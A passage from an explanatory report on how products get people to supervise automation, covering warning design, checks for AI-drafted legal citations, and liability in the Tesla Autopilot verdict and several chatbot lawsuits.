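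The traffic-light ratings shown to AI-trained physicians had a better result, perhaps because other models could easily detect the planted errors. Together with the 2026 experiment on uncertainty scores, this suggests that the usefulness of a warning about a particular answer depends on how well the underlying signal detects errors, because every answer without a warning will look safer than before.

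### Explanations and sources

Green's warning that explanations can lead people to trust wrong recommendations also applies to language models. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

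Contradictions help careful readers, but a company can hardly add them on purpose, and better models will produce fewer. Sources are more practical because they give people something outside the answer to check it against, though they help less if people don't open them. In Kim's 2024 experiment, participants who saw AI answers said they had used the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions, but the researchers recorded clicks for only about a third. One participant said a link title that agreed with the AI was proof enough.

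### Deciding before the AI answers

A more demanding approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions in 2021. Depending on the version, participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's recommendation, or ask to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

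Deciding before seeing the AI's answer gives people an independent opinion to compare with it. It can also make them defend that opinion when the AI is right, so the benefit depends on how good their first decision is. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial were well qualified to read an image before turning on the software's marks. A patient who guesses the cause of a headache before seeing a chatbot's answer gains much less.

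The evidence since 2021 doesn't settle when it matters whether users see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues benefited either way. The order is barely relevant to legal citations, because a lawyer can't usefully judge whether an unfamiliar case exists without looking it up.

### Five ways to get citations checked

Suppose an AI tool drafts a brief with 30 citations. The tool's maker could try to prevent false citations in several ways, and each would leave the lawyer with different work.

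| Design | What the product does | What it leaves for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Footer notice | Displays a reminder that the AI can make mistakes | Remembering to check, finding every case and reading it |
| Tick box | Withholds the draft until the lawyer confirms that they will check it | Finding every case and reading it |
| Links to sources | Opens the cited case at a click | Opening each link and reading the case |
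| Automatic existence check | Looks up each citation in court records and marks any it can't find | Investigating the marked citations and reading the rest |
| Block on unverified citations | Prevents export until the lawyer resolves every marked citation | The same work, but the lawyer can't overlook a marked citation |

The footer is the cheapest design and probably the least effective, for the reasons set out in the warning model. A tick box at least gets the lawyer's attention. Wogalter and colleagues cite experiments in which people noticed, remembered and obeyed a warning more often when they had to handle it physically before using the product. That result may not apply to a lawyer who has ticked the same box a hundred times, and ticking it is much easier than reading 30 cases. A box beside each citation would be harder to tick thoughtlessly than one for the whole brief, but a lawyer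 could still do it.

Links make the check itself easier. They work best if they lead to the passage that supposedly supports the argument, because a link to the first page of a long judgment leaves the lawyer to search for it. The links must also come from a court database, because a model can invent an address as well as a case.

An existence check needs no attention from the lawyer until it finds something, so habituation is less of a problem. But it doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument. If two of 100 citations are fabricated and six refer to real cases that don't support the point, a lawyer who follows half of the links and spots 80% of the errors in the cases they read will leave 4.8 errors on average. A perfect existence check would remove both fabricated citations, but if the lawyer felt reassured and followed only a quarter of the links, an average of 4.8 errors would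 still remain.

The result is still better for the lawyer, because all the remaining errors involve real cases and courts have mostly punished lawyers for fabricated ones, but it may be no better for the client or the judge. The tool should therefore label a citation "case found" rather than "verified", and show the relevant passage next to the sentence that relies on it.

Of the five, only a block stops a lawyer from ignoring a known problem. In the Louisiana case, a law clerk found the false quotations and the lawyer filed new ones anyway. A tool that compared each quotation with its source and refused to export mismatches could have prevented that. A tool that checked only whether the cited case exists could not have, because a fabricated quotation can be attributed to a real case. Like a pre-trade control, a block stops only the errors its designers defined.

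For this task, the best combination is probably a check that each cited case exists, links to the exact passages, and a block only on citations the tool can't match. The lawyer could override the block after recording where they found the case. The lawyer would still have to decide whether the case supports the argument, which requires legal judgement.

### What stronger designs cost

Strong measures annoy people, as frequent false alarms do, and they take time. A 30-second wait before each answer would take up 20 minutes a day for someone who asks 40 questions. A product can use people's time better by interrupting them only when an error is likely or would be serious.

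Users who find a safeguard annoying look for ways around it. Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the steering sensor, and a lawyer can copy a blocked draft into a word processor or leave a case open without reading it. Such workarounds are easier when the product checks for a sign of supervision, such as an open window, than when it checks the work itself. For example, a cited case that isn't in the database will still be missing after the lawyer pastes the draft into another program.

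Checking on users also requires collecting information about them. A car needs a camera pointed at the driver's face. A legal tool that enforces reading would have to record which cases a lawyer opened and for how long, and those records could reveal a client's strategy to the vendor or anyone else who obtained them. Checking that the cited cases exist requires only the list of citations, and a firm could do it on its own computers.

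Strict designs can also drive people to less careful products. Suppose 3% of the citations in briefs filed by a legal tool's users are wrong, and a demanding new procedure would cut this to 1%. If a third of the users switch to a general chatbot and get 8% wrong, the error rate across all their briefs would rise to 3.3%, although the company would see only the improvement among its remaining customers.

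## Who is held responsible when the user did not supervise?

Courts usually blame the user first, but they can also hold a company liable if its design made careless use too easy. In the best-known American case, a jury put 67% of the fault on a distracted Tesla driver and 33% on Tesla, which owes $243 million unless its appeal succeeds. Courts have decided much less about chatbots that give bad medical or legal advice.

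### Warnings and safe design

In the United States, people injured by a product can usually bring two kinds of claim against its maker. In a failure-to-warn claim, they argue that the maker did not adequately warn of a danger that users might not recognise. In a design-defect claim, they argue that the product was unreasonably dangerous, however clear the warning was. Many states apply strict liability to both, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

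Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, which Tesla (2025) sets out in its motion to overturn the verdict. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The first test covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, so a company can't defend a design by assuming everyone will follow the manual, though it doesn't have to make the product foolproof.

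Lawyers have disagreed about how far a warning can excuse a dangerous design. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Under the 1965 version, a product was not defective if it was safe for anyone who followed its warning. The 1998 version rejected this and stated that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. It gives the example of a worker who loses his balance on a garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor, despite a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. A guard might have prevented the injury even though he slipped.

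Under the older view, an instruction to watch the road nearly decides the case in the company's favor, because the car is safe enough if the driver obeys. Under the newer view, a court can ask what the company should have done about drivers who predictably stop watching. States differ in how much of each Restatement they follow.

When several people contributed to an injury, the jury divides the fault among them by percentage. An injured person's own share of the fault reduces what they can collect, and in most states they get nothing if they were mostly to blame.

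### When a doctor stands between the maker and the patient

Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices generally have to warn the doctor rather than the patient. Under this learned intermediary rule, the doctor is supposed to weigh the risks for each patient and explain the ones that matter. In *Felix v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1989), Florida's highest court ruled for the maker of Accutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, because it had given doctors an adequate warning. A patient whose doctor ignores such a warning can still sue the doctor for malpractice.

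A company that sells clinical decision support could make the same defence, but a general notice that AI makes mistakes might not be enough, because the doctor needs to know which patients or findings the software tends to get wrong. The rule mainly concerns warnings, so it would not necessarily protect a company whose product is badly designed, such as one that hides the information a doctor needs to check its output.

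The defence fits consumer chatbots poorly. Patients can't legally get Accutane without a prescription, so a doctor has to be involved, but chatbot users get the answer straight away. Advising them to see a doctor does not ensure that one checks the answer before they act on it.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he was on the phone with an airline to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it. He had pressed the accelerator to drive at 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

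"I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down," McGee told police, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). He settled separately with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who also sued Tesla. They did not dispute that he had been inattentive. As the law firm WSHB explains, they argued that Tesla was independently responsible. Quimbee, a legal education company, lists the three design defects they alleged:

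- The car switched Autopilot off if a driver ignored its reminders, but the driver could get it back at once by shifting into park and then into drive.
- Tesla designed Autopilot for divided highways without cross traffic, but drivers could use it on any road with lane markings.
- The car did not warn McGee or brake when it detected obstacles ahead.

They also claimed that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about relying on Autopilot. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports that this claim rested partly on how hard the warnings were to find. The warnings were in the owner's manual, which was on the car's touchscreen. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that they appeared unambiguous, but she let the design and warning claims go to trial. According to the car site EVMagz, she dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent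 misrepresentation.

The first alleged defect is the most relevant to supervision. Marquette Law School says that the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in the three months he owned it, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla's system had therefore repeatedly detected that he was not supervising, and each time it let him resume using Autopilot after moving a lever. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer suspension would have prevented the crash.

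### Tesla's defence

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, so the cruise control would not brake, and his hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. The company says no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" McGee drove this road every week and had braked at the same stop sign dozens of times. He admitted that it was his job to watch the road and that he would not have crashed if he had.

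Tesla makes three arguments against the warning claim. First, it had no duty to warn of something obvious, and every driver knows that it is dangerous to speed through a stop sign in the dark while feeling around for a phone. Second, it did warn McGee. He had to accept Autopilot's limits before using automatic steering for the first time, and he saw a reminder every time he turned it on. In the 75 seconds before impact, he received one audible alert and four visual ones, including one that the car would not brake because he was pressing the accelerator. Third, McGee never read the manual, and under Florida case law a badly written warning can't have caused an injury if nobody read it.

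Tesla defends its design under a Florida statute that requires juries to judge a product by the technology available when the company made it. Of the more than 70 car models with driver assistance in 2019, only four used a camera to watch the driver, and only one, a Cadillac, restricted the system to approved roads. The Cadillac system was hands-free and depended on maps. Automatic braking reacted to vehicles in the car's own lane. Extending it to objects outside the lane would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there, risking rear-end collisions.

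The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports the appeal, contends that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety feature without several more. It argues that if any feature a reckless driver can misuse exposes its maker to a huge verdict, companies may leave such features out, and careful drivers will lose their protection.

### The plaintiffs' reply

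In September 2026, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. He also said the car gave him no warning (CleanTechnica, 2025), which conflicts with Tesla's account of the alerts.

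An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered the argument about incentives by telling the court that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

Tesla's defence is strongest on automatic braking. Its software had identified the parked Tahoe, but in a background mode that collected data for future features and could not control the brakes. If no car of the time could have stopped, it is hard to call Tesla's defective for not stopping. The defence is much weaker on lockouts, because Tesla already had one and could have lengthened it without a new sensor. The company now suspends repeat offenders for a week.

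Even so, a longer lockout might not have saved Benavides Leon. Without Autopilot, McGee might have left the phone on the floor because he knew that nothing else was steering, or he might have reached for it anyway, as distracted drivers do in ordinary cars. His testimony about what he expected from Autopilot supports the first possibility, but he also said that the car had never stopped at this stop sign unless he braked.

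### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% at fault. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's analysis, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, reports that the jury valued the harm to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and to Angulo at $70 million. Tesla owes its share of that $129 million, about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. These required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

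Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the $243 million verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Gairola (2026) in *Elon Musk's Tesla Must Pay $243 Milllion In 2019 Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

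The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The court had not ruled when Tesla filed a further brief on 9 November 2026, again blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Under the limits Tesla proposed in its 2025 motion, the amount it has to pay could vary widely.

| Result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
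|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's compensation | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as the compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
| No punitive damages, and compensation cut as Tesla asked | $23 million | $0 | $23 million |
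| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second row depends on how the court calculates the cap on punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla counts only its own share of the compensatory damages. If the court used the full $129 million instead, the cap would be $387 million and the punitive award would be below it.

Tesla may have a better chance of avoiding punitive damages than of avoiding all liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, points out that in 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. It argues that such damages are wrong when a company followed industry standards and somebody else was mostly at fault.

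The court could also order a new trial. Tesla objects that the jury heard about other accidents, Elon Musk's public statements and a supposed cover-up of crash data, although the judge had found no bad faith in how the company handled the data. It also argues that the whole verdict must be thrown out if even one of the plaintiffs' theories was legally inadequate, because it is unclear which theories the jury accepted. That uncertainty also limits what other companies can learn from the case, since the jury may have objected to the lockouts, the lack of road restrictions, the warnings or a combination of them.

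The result would also have been different if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing in most states. Benavides Leon and Angulo carried none of the blame. They had also never pressed the button on Tesla's set-up screen agreeing to supervise the car, so its terms did not apply to them.

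### The crash in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver had turned on Full Self-Driving (FSD), but he overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

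Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. He told paramedics that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out", according to Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*, which cites the criminal complaint. Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that nobody has established why he accelerated. The charge remains unproven, and the NTSB has not yet determined the crash's probable cause.

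Both drivers were pressing the accelerator, so that alone does not make the Florida crash Tesla's fault and the Texas crash the driver's. But the override was much more extreme in the Texas crash, in Katy. McGee, the Florida driver, wanted to go faster than the cruise control's setting, which is a common reason to press the pedal, whereas few drivers would deliberately press it to the floor on a residential street that was about to end.

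In Texas, manslaughter means recklessly causing a death, so the criminal court will consider the driver's conduct and does not need to divide the blame. The victim's family has separately sued both the driver and Tesla. A civil jury could assign nearly all the blame to the driver and still consider whether a car with forward-facing cameras should respond to a fully pressed accelerator when there is a house in front of it. If the driver turns out to have been unconscious, the case against him would weaken and the question about the car's design would become more important.

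### When the advertising contradicts the warning

A company can undermine its own warning by advertising a product as if it needed no supervision. Marquette Law School describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons." It later emerged that Tesla had staged the video.

Tesla says McGee never heard or read Musk's statements, so they can't have misled him. That matters for the warning claim, but the consumer-expectations test concerns what an ordinary buyer would expect, which years of publicity can shape even if one driver missed it. Judge Bloom allowed statements about Autopilot in general for this reason and excluded predictions about fully self-driving cars. According to Hanson Bridgett, the judge also criticised the plaintiffs for taking Musk's words out of context in a "misleading" and "manipulative" way.

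In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of deceptive advertising through the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and related claims. The DMV did not have to prove that anyone had crashed. Tesla pointed to its statements that drivers had to supervise, but the DMV replied that these contradicted the names without correcting the false impression. An administrative judge agreed that the marketing was misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to comply. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its more advanced system. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla has challenged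 the finding in court.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising nationally, takes a similar view of disclaimers. Under its 2013 guide to online advertising, a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't make a false one acceptable. Adding "you must keep watching the road" to "steers itself on motorways" qualifies the claim, but adding it to "drives itself" comes closer to contradicting it. The FTC considers an advertisement's overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so accurate small print may not make up for a misleading headline.

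DoNotPay, an American company, advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. An FTC order finalised in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the case, and stop claiming that its service matched a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

Tesla has also asked a federal appeals court to break up class actions by customers who say its advertising deceived them about self-driving. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that nothing proves every customer saw the disputed statement on its website. The DMV did not need to prove that every customer saw it, which is one reason a regulator can act where customers struggle.

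### Suits over chatbots' advice

No court appears to have held an AI company liable after a trial for a chatbot's wrong medical or legal advice. Courts have so far ruled on related questions, and they have given disclaimers more weight in some situations than in others.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued over a ChatGPT answer to a journalist that falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. The court based its decision partly on ChatGPT's warnings to the journalist that it could be wrong, which meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist soon found out that the claim was false and never published it. A patient who followed a wrong answer about a drug would have a very different case, because the harm would already have happened.

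Air Canada lost a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. Its chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a discount after travelling. The airline argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 for the fare difference. The same reasoning could apply to any company whose chatbot gives a wrong answer that is corrected elsewhere on its website.

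Before applying product liability to a chatbot, an American court has to decide whether the chatbot's answers are part of a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which are technical tools like a compass. A chatbot produces words, like the encyclopedia, but it is also a tool that people follow, like the chart. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's death by suicide after he became attached to a companion chatbot. A Florida federal judge ruled in May 2025 that she could bring product claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the claims.

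The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025, blaming ChatGPT's design (*Raine v. OpenAI*). OpenAI's defence relies partly on its supervision requirement. In its answer to the complaint, the company said that ChatGPT had directed their son more than 100 times to seek help and that its terms told users not to treat the output as their only source of truth. As in the Tesla case, the dispute is partly about whether repeated warnings are enough once a product has data suggesting that its user is ignoring them.

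An American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and that the insurer had to pay to answer her filings. The allegations are untested. Like Angulo, the insurer is a third party that never accepted the product's terms, so OpenAI may find it harder to argue that the user should have consulted a lawyer.

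### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

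One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people attributed to operator error. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly with confusing information and little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

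The law can concentrate blame on the human supervisor, as it did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety operator was streaming a television programme instead of watching the road. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

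Defenders of personal responsibility reply that the nearest human is often the person who could have prevented the harm most easily. McGee only had to leave his phone on the floor. If drivers believed the manufacturer would be held responsible for their carelessness, some would be more careless, and bystanders would be hurt. A clear rule also lets people know in advance what they must do, whereas a jury assigns percentages of fault only after the harm has happened.

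This is a good reply when the person can do what the rule asks. A lawyer can look up a citation, and a driver can ignore a phone. The reply is much weaker for a driver whose car pulls away from a red light without warning, or one who must stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Punishing those people may satisfy a wish for justice, but it won't help them react faster or pay attention for longer. Elish's argument fits McGee only partly, because he had a great deal of control over the car and used it badly.

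Blaming the user also weakens the company's incentive to improve the product. Suppose that better driver monitoring would prevent 100 crashes, each causing $1 million of harm, of which 80 would injure only the driver and 20 only a bystander. If juries always put 67% of the fault on the driver, the drivers collect nothing in most states, and the bystanders collect a total of $6.6 million from the company. If the monitoring costs $20 million, the company would lose money by installing it, even though it would prevent $100 million of harm.

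Punitive damages can make up the difference, but not reliably, because awards as large as $200 million are rare and the company may have them overturned on appeal years later. A regulator can require better monitoring before the car goes on sale, as European authorities have done with Tesla, instead of waiting until a bystander is hurt.
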